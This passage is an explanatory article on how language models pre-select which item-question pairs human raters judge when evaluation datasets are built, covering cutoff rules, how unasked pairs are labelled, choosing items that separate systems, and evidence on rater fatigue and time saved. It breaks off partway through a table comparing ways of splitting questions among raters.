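# How language models choose the questions human raters answer, and what this does to evaluation datasets

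## What it means for a model to choose raters' questions

Developers compare language models by testing them on evaluation datasets, which are collections of material that people have already judged. These people, called raters, annotators or assessors, read conversations, translations or search results and answer questions about them. The tested model answers the same questions and scores well when its answers match theirs. Careful judging is slow, and even a modest dataset can need more answers than its builders can pay for. Many builders therefore first use a model to choose which questions the raters will see. This practice is called pre-selection, and the model is called the selector. The answers still come from people, but the dataset has them only for the questions the selector chose.

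### From items to gold labels

An item is whatever the raters judge, such as a conversation between a person and a chatbot. A question is one thing the builders want to know about an item, such as "does this reply flatter the user?" One item and one question make a pair, which the builders either put to a rater or leave out.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Raters answered sixteen questions about each conversation with "yes", "no" or "unsure", which makes 5,600 pairs of conversation and question. Eight of the questions concerned harmful content, four unfair bias, two breaches of policy, one misinformation and one political affiliation.

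Raters disagree, so builders usually give each pair to several raters and apply a rule to their answers. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers that used human raters to evaluate long machine-written texts. The most common number of raters was three, and the most common format was a yes/no judgment. Only about 30% of the papers explained how they settled disagreements, most often by majority vote. The answer this rule produces goes into the finished dataset as the gold label, which evaluators score models against.

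Some of these labels are less certain than the word "gold" suggests. Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, asked analysts whether passages from company accounts satisfied particular paragraphs of the International Financial Reporting Standards. Of the 161 pairs that three analysts labelled, all three agreed on 81 and split two to one on 75. These were hard cases, since language models had already disagreed about them. A majority label published without the vote counts looks the same whether the vote was unanimous or two to one. Aroyo and colleagues published the spread of votes because they regard disagreement between groups of raters on safety questions as information.

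For yes/no questions, evaluators commonly report three numbers:

- Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers whose gold label is also "yes".
- Recall is the share of the gold "yes" labels that the model also answered "yes".
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high.

### Forty thousand pairs

Suppose a team has 1,000 conversations and wants answers to 40 yes/no questions about each. That makes 40,000 pairs of a conversation and a question. With three raters per pair, the team needs 120,000 answers. If the true answer is "yes" for only 2,000 pairs, an average of two per conversation, then 114,000 of those answers concern pairs where the true answer is "no".

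Because "yes" is rare, accuracy is not very informative here. A model that answers "no" to everything is right on 95% of the pairs but finds none of the "yes" pairs. A more useful model might answer "yes" 2,400 times and be right 1,800 times, for a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of about 0.82. Calculating these figures requires the correct label for all 40,000 pairs.

The invented numbers are modest compared with those of real projects. A second DICES collection has 990 conversations, 24 safety criteria and 60 to 70 raters per conversation, or roughly 1.5 million answers if every rater addressed every criterion. Aroyo and colleagues wanted that many raters so they could study disagreement. With the three to five raters they describe as usual, the same conversations and criteria would still require about 70,000 to 120,000 answers.

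If a selector picks five questions per conversation, the raters judge 5,000 pairs and give 15,000 answers, an eighth of the original load. The other 35,000 are unasked pairs, which no human has judged, and they include every true "yes" pair the selector misses. Five questions drawn at random from each conversation would catch only about 250 of the 2,000 true "yes" pairs, so the scheme is worth using only if the selector does far better than chance.

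Akasukpe and colleagues used a model to choose the pairs of texts for their accounting benchmark. They started with 4,000 passages from company filings and 3,489 regulatory paragraphs, which make nearly 14 million possible pairs. To narrow these down, they used an encoder, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers that can be compared for similarity. They kept the five most similar regulatory paragraphs for each passage, which left 20,000 pairs, about one in 700.

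### Older roots

Machines were narrowing down what people judge before language models existed. Early tests of search engines assumed that someone had judged every document for every query (Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin, *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, 2024). When collections grew too large for this, evaluators turned to pooling, in which the competing search systems choose the documents that people judge. In active learning, a method for training models with less labeling, a model picks its own training examples, often the ones it is least confident about, and people label only those. A skewed choice does less harm there than in an evaluation dataset, where the chosen examples are the test, because developers can test the trained model on a separate, representative sample. In search evaluation, language models came in as a second filter on the pool. *DepreSym*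 (2023), which presents a collection of sentences about symptoms of depression, proposed using GPT-4 to remove the irrelevant ones before people saw them, which would have spared each assessor about 15,000 of 21,580 sentences.

### Choosing, suggesting and judging

A model can help label a dataset in three ways that are easy to confuse. It can choose which questions people answer (pre-selection), suggest answers for people to review, or label the data alone.

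The 2024 Text Retrieval Conference, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's annual evaluation of search systems, compared these practices. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways of judging whether a passage answers a query. All four started from pools of the top 20 passages from each competing system.

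In the fully manual arrangement, assessors graded the whole pool. In the filtering arrangement, a GPT-4o-based tool named UMBRELA first removed every passage it labeled irrelevant, and the assessors graded the rest without seeing the tool's grades. This is pure pre-selection, since the assessors did the same task with fewer passages, an average of 188 per query instead of 305. Under post-editing, UMBRELA removed passages in the same way, but the assessors saw its grades for the remaining passages, which were sorted by grade. In the fully automatic arrangement, UMBRELA's grades were used unchanged for all 301 queries. The assessors covered about 30 queries under each of the other arrangements.

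A model can also suggest answers without selecting the questions. In the survey experiment of *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), raters were asked all seven or nine questions about every quotation, but the help they got from a model varied. *AIANO* (Khattab, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotation tool in which a model drafts an answer from passages the annotator has highlighted, and the annotator accepts, edits or overrides the draft. In *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (2024), Wang, Stevens and colleagues at Meta gave annotators a form about social media comments, with boxes already ticked wherever a model's confidence reached 0.5. They call those answers "pre-selected", which can be confusing because the annotators still saw every question.

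The distinction between suggesting and dropping matters because a person sees each suggestion and may notice a bad one, whereas nobody sees a pair that the model wrongly drops.

Many working pipelines both select items for people to review and suggest answers, as the post-editing arrangement did. According to *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), the dominant way to divide labelling work between people and language models is to have the model label every item and use a confidence score to decide which ones people review. If reviewers also see the model's label, they get a suggested answer with each selected item. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) concerns two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. A language model judges each formula and writes a correction if it finds a fault, so a single pass produces both a list of formulas for people to check and a proposed answer for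 each.

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), an early attempt to classify these arrangements, orders them by how humans and machines divide the work of judging. Its scale has four levels: human judgment, AI assistance, human verification and full automation. Filtering is hard to place on this scale because it combines the first level with the last. Human assessors worked unaided on the passages that UMBRELA kept, but only UMBRELA judged the passages it dropped.

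### Three fates of an unasked pair

In one conversation from the invented dataset, the chatbot's last reply flatters the user, but the selector has left the flattery question out of the five it chose. The correct label is "yes", but no rater has given it, so the builders have to decide what to put in the dataset for that question.

They can record the pair as "no". A tested model that detects the flattery then gets a false positive, which lowers its precision, while a model that misses the flattery is not penalized.

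They can leave the label missing and score models only on the pairs that raters judged. This pair then gives neither model an advantage over the other.

They can also fill the gap with the selector's own answer. If the selector kept the questions it expected to come out "yes", its answer to an omitted question is presumably "no", so this gives the same result as recording "no" for every omitted question. The results differ if the selector sends raters the pairs it is unsure about, because the confident answers that go straight into the dataset then include both "yes" and "no".

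Whether pre-selection distorts a comparison between models, and in whose favour, depends largely on how a dataset's builders treat the questions that raters were never asked, and published datasets differ on this. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) relabelled a well-known set of photographs with 1,000 possible classes. Image models proposed about seven classes per picture, and five raters said whether each was present. A tested model's top answer counts as correct only if it is among the labels kept after this review, so a class that no model proposed is in effect treated as absent. This is partly justified, because the proposals covered 97.1% of the correct classes on 256 pictures that experts had labelled. That figure is probably slightly too high, since the team used the same pictures to choose which models would make the proposals.

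In *The Open Images Dataset V4*, Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018) had 19,794 classes and treated unverified ones as unknown instead of absent. For their test images, people verified only the classes that a classifier had scored above 0.5. This avoids false "no" labels but makes the test narrower. Akasukpe and colleagues accept the same limit at their retrieval stage. They don't label regulations outside the top five, so their benchmark measures whether a model can check a passage against a rule the encoder has already found, but not whether the model could have found the rule itself.

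Later in the same project, the team filled gaps with model answers. Three language models from different companies labelled all 20,000 pairs, and the team kept the labels they agreed on. People decided only the pairs on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' labels. As a result, 11,161 of the benchmark's 19,998 labels (56%) come from models alone. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026) proposes a similar division for new search collections, in which people judge part of the pool and a language model extends the coverage.

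Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin tested how much the choice can matter on three search collections. They deleted 90% of the judgments that had marked a passage as at least related to its query, ranked the competing systems again, and compared the new order with the original using Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. Tau fell to between 0.51 and 0.72 when they counted the passages with deleted judgments as irrelevant, but stayed above 0.92 when GPT-3.5 supplied the missing judgments.

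That test was especially hard on the "no" option because it deleted only positive judgments, so "no" was wrong every time. In the invented dataset, by contrast, pre-selection leaves 35,000 pairs unasked, and at least 33,000 of them really are "no", so recording them all as "no" is right at least 94% of the time. The test also deleted judgments at random, whereas a selector tends to skip particular kinds of pairs. Filling the gaps with a language model's labels causes problems too. *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?* (2024) found that a search system that had not contributed to the pool could gain or lose heavily depending on which model filled the gaps, and that the effect grew with the number of gaps. The paper recommends having the model label the entire pool instead, so that every system at least faces the same bias.

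Dataset builders can also have people consider every pair of item and question, including those the model didn't select. For *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of 257 papers, a language model proposed tags for the concerns each paper raised. The reviewers checked every proposed tag and searched each paper for concerns the model had missed. This approach loses much of the work the model would otherwise save, because someone has to read every item with the whole list of questions in mind.

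## How the selecting model decides what to ask

Pre-selection saves work only if raters don't read every pair, so it matters a great deal how the builders decide which pairs to leave out. They choose what the selector returns, where to cut its list, and what kind of pairs the cut is meant to find.

### From scores to a rater's screen

In the invented dataset, the selector receives one conversation, the 40 questions and an instruction, such as to estimate how likely a careful rater is to answer "yes" to each question. It can return 40 scores between 0 and 1, or a short list of questions. Scores let the builders change the cutoff later without running the model again.

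Some selectors give only a yes or a no. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, used the open model Llama-3.3-70B to decide whether each comment discussed immigration, migrants or related policies. The team chose Llama because it could process comments cheaply in bulk, and used it as a high-recall filter, meaning it should drop few relevant comments even if it lets some irrelevant ones through. Two stronger language models, rather than people, then labelled the 25,974 comments in the filtered pool.

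When the selector returns scores, a rule makes the cut. A threshold keeps every pair above a certain score. A top-k rule keeps a fixed number of questions per item, whatever their scores. With invented but plausible figures for the 40,000 pairs, the options might compare like this:

| Cut | Pairs asked | Answers from three raters | True "yes" pairs kept | True "yes" pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
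| None | 40,000 | 120,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Score of at least 0.1 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 1,900 | 100 |
| Top five per conversation | 5,000 | 15,000 | 1,700 | 300 |
| Score of at least 0.5 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 1,500 | 500 |

A lower threshold misses fewer "yes" pairs but saves less work. At 0.5, raters give six answers for every "yes" pair they see. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 adds 400 "yes" pairs but requires 18,000 more answers, or 45 for each added pair. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how missed labels affect the final scores. The builders can fill in the last two columns only if people have judged some conversations against all 40 questions.

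The top-five rule makes the workload predictable, which helps when raters are paid per conversation. But a conversation with eight true "yes" answers loses at least three of them, and raters still answer five questions about a conversation with none. A threshold lets the number of questions vary with the conversation, but it can filter out particular questions too often. If the selector gives high scores for swearing but rarely goes above 0.3 for subtle flattery, a single threshold of 0.5 will remove nearly all the flattery questions from the dataset. Setting a separate threshold for each question would fix this but require more trial labelling.

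Finally, the interface shows the rater the remaining questions. The builders decide whether it also shows the selector's scores and whether raters can add a question they think is missing. If raters can't add questions, one who notices flattery that no question covers has nowhere to record it.

### Likely positives, likely faults and doubtful cases

Relevance selection keeps the pairs with the highest scores and suits datasets where "yes" is rare. UMBRELA's filtering at the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference is an example. With the 0.5 threshold above, half of the pairs that raters see are true "yes" pairs, compared with 5% of all 40,000. Selection also removes many of the "no" pairs that a tested model might wrongly mark "yes", so the model's precision can look better on the remaining pairs than it would on the full set.

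People who evaluate translations are mostly looking for errors, so they can save time by skipping translations that seem to have none. In one recent evaluation, raters skipped the items in which automatic metrics, programs that score a translation without human help, found no errors. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, point out that this gives the dataset's builders no control over how many items remain. They add that relying on a metric can also hide a translation system's weaknesses, which is a more serious problem. If a system fails on a certain kind of sentence and the metric misses the errors, no rater reads those translations.

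Another rule sends people the doubtful cases, those with a middling score or those on which several models disagree. Akasukpe and colleagues used disagreement between three models to decide which accounting pairs their analysts would label. Confidence-based routing similarly sends people the items on which a model has low confidence. These methods miss mistakes that models make confidently. If all three models in the accounting study make the same error, for example, the pair never reaches an analyst.

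*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual project on inferring speakers' attributes from what they say, used disagreement more cautiously. Annotators first labelled more than 10,000 instances, and saw the models' outputs only after making their own judgments. An expert then reviewed a subset that concentrated on disagreements. Some of the original labels turned out to be incomplete. For example, annotators had overlooked "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!") as evidence for the label "vegetarian", which the language model had caught. People had already labelled the instances outside the expert's subset, so selection decided only which instances were reviewed again. This is much safer than selecting which instances people label in the first place, but it saves no work in the first round.

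In failure selection, test builders run one or more models on candidate questions and keep those the models answer wrongly. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, used a similar method, removing questions that most of a group of small models got right. Failure selection makes a test harder and leaves room to measure stronger models. It also tends to collect questions with faulty answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. People therefore need to check the remaining questions with particular care.

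### Items that separate the systems

The rules so far don't account for whether a rater's answer is likely to change the result. If the aim is to find the best of several systems, rating an item that they all handle well or all fail is of little help.

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, tried to put such items at the back of the queue. Their raters saw a prompt with replies from two models and either picked the better reply or declared a tie. The team wanted the prompts most likely to produce a clear preference to come first, and used the models' own probabilities to find them. A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, that it writes. The team normalised these probabilities for the two replies, giving lists p_A and p_B, and measured how far apart they were in two ways:

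- KL divergence = Σ p_A log(p_A ÷ p_B), which is zero when the lists are identical
- Cross-entropy = −Σ p_A log p_B

Prompts with high KL divergence or cross-entropy went first. The widely quoted result is that this cut ties by up to 54% among the top 20% of prompts, compared with random order. That figure comes from using KL divergence in a single comparison, between the 11-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Google's Flan-T5. For two sizes of another model, Dolly, the cut was 22%. In a comparison of the larger Flan-T5 with the larger Dolly, KL divergence produced 1.4% more ties than random order, while cross-entropy produced about 10% fewer. Boubdir and colleagues say the gains were smaller because unrelated models tie less often in the first place.

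They also calculated Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess that turns wins and losses into a ranking. A random 30% of the prompts put the weaker model ahead in both same-family comparisons, while the ranked prompts gave the same order as the full set. The match is less impressive for Dolly, whose two models were nearly tied on the full set, at 1,403 and 1,397. All of the models are long obsolete and the percentages may not carry over to current systems, so the study is mainly of interest for its method.

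Boubdir and colleagues warn that their ranking over-represents prompts on which the models differ sharply. They meant it to decide which prompts to rate first on a limited budget, not to exclude prompts from a dataset. A dataset with few ties can show which of two models is better but exaggerate how often a user would notice the difference.

Zouhar and colleagues studied the harder case of ranking many systems at once, and released their methods as a software package called subset2evaluate. They give each item x a cost and a utility, which is an estimate of how much the item will help to rank the systems. They then choose the items that maximize Σ Utility(x) while keeping Σ Cost(x) within the budget. If every item costs the same, they can take the items with the highest utility until the budget is spent. Adding up utilities ignores overlap, so two nearly identical sentences can both rank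 high. The team tried methods that account for overlap and found no improvement.

They compared five ways of estimating utility. Four are fairly simple: the average metric score across systems, with low-scoring items chosen first; the variance of those scores; how closely the metric's ranking of the systems on one item matches its ranking over all items; and how much the systems' outputs differ.

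The fifth method comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to choose questions. It models a system's expected score on an item as c ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones, and c is the highest achievable score. The utility is a × b, so the method favours items that are both hard and discriminating.

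The team tested the methods on data that people had already rated in full. The translation data covered nine language pairs from the 2023 evaluation of the Conference on Machine Translation, and the summarisation data covered 17 systems on 100 texts. The team selected between 5% and 50% of the translation items and compared the resulting ranking of systems with the ranking from all the items. They used soft pairwise accuracy, which compares the two rankings pair by pair and accounts for the statistical confidence in each ordering. The table shows how much data each method needed to match random selection, averaged over selection sizes. For example, 80% means that 80 chosen items did as well as 100 random ones.

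| Items the method favours | Translation | Translation, before outputs exist | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low average metric score | 85.0% | 106.9% | 73.7% |
| High variance in metric score | 81.0% | 97.2% | 82.8% |
| Ranking consistent with the whole set | 71.4% | 90.1% | 70.6% |
| Diverse outputs | 76.8% | 78.7% | 88.7% |
| Hard and discriminating | 87.2% | 91.5% | 99.5% |

The middle column covers the common case where competition organisers have to choose the test texts before anyone has translated them, so no outputs or metric scores are available. For this case the team trained models to predict how useful an item would be from the source text alone. Predicting output diversity kept nearly all of that method's saving, and predicting which texts were hard and discriminating kept about two thirds. Picking texts that looked hard was worse than picking at random.

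The accuracy gains look modest. When the team required each subset to contain equal numbers of items from each domain, such as news or chat, random selection scored 91.3% and the best method 93.2%. Random selection is hard to beat, and a gain of about two points matters mainly because ratings are expensive enough to make a saving of 20% to 30% worthwhile.

Part of that saving can disappear if the chosen items take longer to judge. In one translation campaign, three-word items took raters less than 10 seconds, while some longer ones took more than three minutes. Items with low metric scores also tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.33. The team therefore ran a version that used text length to estimate roughly how long each item would take to judge. Random selection improved by 2.3 points to 93.9%, probably because the same budget covered more short items. The best utility estimate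 raised this to 94.8%, a smaller gain of 0.9 points.

The results also depend on the metric. With BLEU and chrF, older metrics that count matching strings of text, selection did no better than random choice, or did worse. BERTScore, which compares texts using a pre-trained language model, was good enough. Zouhar and colleagues recommend variance or consistency when a reliable metric exists, and output diversity when it doesn't. They advise against choosing items by low average score because it adds rating time and can disadvantage a system whose own failures helped to pick the items.

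The consistency method has good results but deserves some caution too, because it favours items on which the metric ranks systems much as it does overall. If the metric consistently overrates one system, the method could favour the items on which that system's advantage looks most convincing. Human raters would still score the translations themselves, but they would have fewer chances to find that system's weaknesses.

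### One named emotion at a time

In a group of datasets from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open data and models, the rater's task is about as narrow as it can be. All the datasets use the same list of 40 emotions, and in most, an expert hears or sees an item and judges whether one named emotion is present.

Asking experts about one emotion per image requires far fewer answers than asking about every emotion. *EMONET-FACE* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of AI-generated faces labelled both ways. For one part, experts rated all 40 emotions on 2,500 images, with four ratings per image, giving 400,000 scores. Another part covers 19,999 images with only 65,686 yes/no answers, each about a single target emotion. If one expert confirmed the emotion, a second checked it, and then a third. A separate round deliberately used images without the target emotion,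 so that the experts also had something to reject.

EmoNet-Voice (2025) applied the idea to synthetic speech. An OpenAI audio model performed scenes written to evoke particular emotions, and experts with psychology degrees graded the named emotion as absent, mild or intense. The benchmark includes only labels on which three experts agreed exactly, which gives 4,692 clips (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025, *DO THEY SEE WHAT WE SEE?*). The generation prompt, not a selecting model, most likely determined which emotion the experts judged. If the prompt called for bitterness, for example, they were probably asked whether the clip sounded bitter. This avoids a selecting model's errors, but the experts aren't asked about other emotions the clip may convey, such as tiredness in a bitter performance.

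Natural speech has no generation prompt to determine which emotions to ask raters about, so *VOICENET* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to choose them. The classifier scored each of the 3,944 collected clips for the 40 emotions. Experts then judged 7,988 pairs of clip and emotion, about two per clip and roughly 5% of the 157,760 possible pairs. Nearly all of the judged pairs received ratings from three experts.

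The team asked about an emotion that the classifier predicted was present in 4,000 pairs, about half of the total. It asked about a natural opposite of the predicted emotion in another 2,000, and about an emotion that the classifier had ranked last or second to last in the other 1,988. The experts therefore could not assume that the answer was "yes".

The experts confirmed 79% of the predicted emotions by majority vote. They also found between 35% and 38% of the opposite and low-ranked emotions to be present. Some of these unexpected "yes" labels are probably noise, because the experts agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would produce (Fleiss' kappa was 0.086, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). The vote counts don't show how many are noise. If the labels are accurate, a selector that asked only about its own predictions would miss many emotions that people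 hear.

Schuhmann and colleagues note that the classifier was trained on synthetic speech, so its choices could bias which clips and emotions enter a benchmark of real speech. They write that the balanced question types and the use of human votes as labels "mitigate but do not remove this circularity". The training speech may be closer to the test speech than this suggests, at least for some versions of the classifier. The description of one published version, LAION's *Empathic-Insight-Voice-Small*, lists about 5,000 hours of "in the wild" recordings and a similar amount of synthetic speech.

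They designed the question types to balance present and absent emotions, and their argument does not involve rater fatigue. The two studies of informative items emphasise cost rather than fatigue. Boubdir and colleagues come closest to a concern for raters' welfare when they remark that safety evaluation can expose people to toxic content and harm their mental health.

For a second part of VoiceNet, the team started with a question about speaking style, such as whether a voice had a certain level of breathiness, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to find suitable clips, rather than choosing a question for a given clip. Raters then judged equal numbers of clips that supposedly matched the level and clips from a clearly different level. Leaving out neighbouring levels should have made each judgment easier, but it also removed borderline cases that might be useful in a fine-grained test.

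The raters could not do the task reliably. Their majority answer was "yes" for only 28% of the pairs. Even if all of those pairs were supposed matches, the raters would have confirmed only about 57% of Gemini's matches. Agreement on the clips with three ratings was slightly below chance (kappa = −0.022), so it is unclear from these votes whether Gemini chose badly or the raters could not hear the differences. Schuhmann and colleagues blame the level definitions and the difficulty of the listening task, and advise against using this part to rank models.

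## Whether shorter question lists reduce fatigue and cost

Cutting the list from 40 questions to five could save money and reduce raters' fatigue, but one benefit doesn't guarantee the other. The time the work takes depends on how long each answer needs as well as on the number of questions. Fatigue makes raters less careful as they go on, and counting questions or hours doesn't measure that decline.

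### Signs of fatigue

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. After a training round, the students labelled seven batches of 500 tweets. Their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the students. The team interprets the longer runs as a sign that the students were labelling on "autopilot".

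The increase in run length is weak evidence by itself, because a modest shift towards the most common labels could explain much of it. When labels are in random order, the average run length is 1 ÷ (1 − Σp²), where p is each label's share of the total. This is about 1.6 for the mix of labels in the finished dataset.

Agreement depended most on how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. It was 0.98 when they all labelled it within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Labelling speed made no difference. The later batches stretched over more days and overlapped with coursework deadlines, so the effects of fatigue, other commitments and drifting standards are hard to separate. The students couldn't see one another's labels, but the close timing suggests they sometimes worked side by side, which may have helped them agree. Each tweet came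 with only one question, so the study can't show whether a shorter list would have helped.

In a larger experiment, *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 917 crowdworkers to five layouts of the same task. Each worker judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. In two of the layouts, workers answered one question for all their tweets, then went through the tweets again to answer the other. Workers reported offensive language in 59.0% of cases when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%.

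Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as one reason these two layouts gave relatively poor results, but they did not test this. Judging the tweets on one question first could also have changed the answers to the other. The layout with both questions on one screen needed the fewest clicks and produced the fewest "yes" answers to each question. Making the task easier can therefore change the labels, and the experiment doesn't show which layout's labels were best.

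Survey researchers have studied long lists of questions more directly. *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality* (Galesic and Bosnjak, 2009) examined a web survey in which, according to Revilla and Hoehne (2020), people skipped questions near the end more often and gave shorter answers to open-ended ones. *Effects of questionnaire length* (Sandelin, 2022) describes evidence that people with longer questionnaires also answer faster and more uniformly. The effect on participation is less clear, since several studies found none when people weren't told the length in advance.

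Survey research is the best support for the idea that long lists lower quality, but rating is a different task. Survey respondents mostly report their own views and can quit when they get bored, while raters are paid to judge someone else's text. A list of forty yes/no questions is also short for a survey, although a rater has to answer it again for each conversation.

### Pre-filled errors and skipped translations

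In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) measured how much time model assistance saves. They used 13 sets of English-to-German translations from the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), including one by human translators. Each set had 207 segments, averaging 18 words each. The usual procedure was Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which annotators mark each error as minor or major and then score the translation from 0 to 100.

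In the assisted version, a GPT-4-based tool called GEMBA marked likely errors first. The 21 annotators, all professional translators, could change or delete these marks and add their own. They still chose the score themselves. The team wanted a tool that marked too much rather than too little, because deleting a false mark is quicker than searching for a missed error.

With assistance from GEMBA, the time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but the time per segment fell only from 58 to 52 seconds, or about 10%. The 10% is the relevant figure for a team that pays by the hour. The time per error fell more because the assisted annotations contained 1.63 errors per segment, compared with 0.45 without assistance. GEMBA had marked 1.51 per segment before the annotators started. The 71-second figure is hard to reconcile with the other averages, since 58 seconds divided by 0.45 errors is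 about 129 seconds per error.

Assistance also raised the correlation between two annotators' scores from 0.38 to 0.53, and the team estimates that 2,000 assisted annotations could rank the systems as accurately as 2,500 unassisted ones. Some of the higher agreement presumably comes from annotators starting with the same marks.

The study's test of skipping segments is closer to pre-selection. GEMBA marked no errors in about 24% of segments, and annotators added none to 88% of these. When the team recalculated the results with a perfect score for every segment GEMBA had marked error-free, only one pair of systems changed places. Leaving out the source segments that GEMBA had marked error-free for most systems also changed the order of just one pair. Either method would save almost 25% of the annotation budget. If the skipped segments would have taken an average amount of time to annotate,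 skipping and pre-filling together would cut the total by about a third.

These savings are calculated from translations that people had already rated, and no annotators worked with the shortened set. Annotators marked errors in 12% of the segments that GEMBA had left unmarked, and skipping unmarked segments would miss those errors. The true share of unmarked segments with errors could be higher, because seeing no marks may have discouraged annotators from looking closely.

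Zouhar and colleagues tested for this kind of over-reliance by planting obvious errors, such as a nonsensical phrase about squirrels, and leaving them unmarked. Assisted annotators marked 71% of the planted errors, compared with 56% for unassisted annotators, but they scored the damaged translation below the original in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% without assistance. Assisted annotators edited GEMBA's marks at a similar rate throughout the task, with no sign of growing reliance. They also became more sceptical after seeing GEMBA fail, accepting 84% of its marks in the document before a planted error and 73% in the one after. The results are fairly reassuring about obvious errors but provide little evidence about subtle ones.

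The planted errors also couldn't show whether annotators accept false marks. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding false error marks to annotations that professional raters then reviewed. On average, raters left 13% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 25% in English-to-German ones, though a few raters kept far more than the rest.

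In that study, starting from a model's marks reduced annotation time by only 12% for Chinese-to-English and 2% for English-to-German. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, suggested labels did not speed up the crowdworkers at all. Unassisted raters in Riley and colleagues' study found 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems, one of which was GEMBA. The sharp fall in time per error in the earlier study may therefore be due in large part to how few errors its unassisted annotators marked.

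Skipping may also work less well on longer texts. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared human raters with four language models on mostly long segments. When one rater's annotations were scored against another's on the 2023 WMT data, the F1 for identifying error-free segments was only 0.10. The best model reached 0.15. Raters often disagree about whether a small flaw in a long passage counts as an error, so there is no consistent standard for a model to follow when identifying correct translations.

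WMT has since adopted other ways to save work. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025) reports that professional annotators used ESA for all but two of the language pairs they evaluated. They rated only half of the test material, for which the organisers chose the texts whose translations differed most. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes the annotation software that WMT chose for 2026, which can pre-fill errors. But WMT (2026) instead plans to use contrastive evaluation, in which annotators see several translations together, and a sampling method that adjusts what they rate as results come in.

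The table shows how far each study dealt with the number of judgments, the time they took and fatigue.

| Study | Number of judgments | Time | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulmumin and colleagues | One per tweet throughout | Seconds between labels | Indirect signs: longer runs, falling agreement |
| Kern and colleagues | Two per tweet in every layout | Not analysed | Suggested as a cause but not tested |
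| Galesic and Bosnjak | Early and late questions compared | Questionnaire length | Indirect signs: skipped questions, shorter answers |
| Zouhar and colleagues | Cut by almost 25%, in a recalculation | Per segment and per error | Not measured |
| Riley and colleagues | Same segments with and without marks | Total annotation time | Not measured |

### An eighth of the questions, over half the time

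In the invented dataset, keeping the top five questions per conversation cuts the number of answers by 87.5%. The time raters spend falls by less, because they still have to read every conversation and most of the dropped questions are quick to answer, such as whether a chat about pasta contains threats of violence.

Suppose a rater takes two minutes to read a conversation. Each of the selector's top five questions then takes 15 seconds to answer, because "yes" is plausible, and each of the other 35 takes four seconds. Including the reading, the full list takes 335 seconds and the short one takes 195. The time falls by 42%, while the number of questions falls by 87.5%.

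The saving depends on how quickly raters can give an easy "no". For some questions, a careful "no" requires rechecking the whole conversation. If all 40 questions take 15 seconds each, the saving rises to 73%, but it can't reach 87.5% unless reading takes no time. Similarly, the roughly 40% smaller pools at the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference could save less than 40% of judging time if the remaining passages take longer to judge than the ones removed.

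True "yes" pairs also make up a larger share of the short list, at 34% (1,700 of 5,000) compared with 5% of the full list. This makes the work less monotonous and careless answers easier to spot, because a rater who always answers "no" is right only 66% of the time instead of 95%. But every remaining question needs some thought, so five hard questions may not be much less tiring than five hard ones mixed with 35 easy ones.

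Dataset builders could test whether shorter lists reduce fatigue by randomly assigning raters to the full or short list, then comparing their accuracy on the shared questions at the start and end of a session. None of the rating studies in the table did this.

### Splitting the list, sharing the reading and taking breaks

Builders can also shorten the list without a model by dividing the questions among raters at random. This removes the selector's blind spots, but each additional rater has to read the conversation too. With the same invented timings, the options for 1,000 conversations are:

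| Arrangement | Answers | Readings | Hours | True "yes" pairs asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters answer all 40 questions | 120,000 | 3,000 | 279 | 2,000 |
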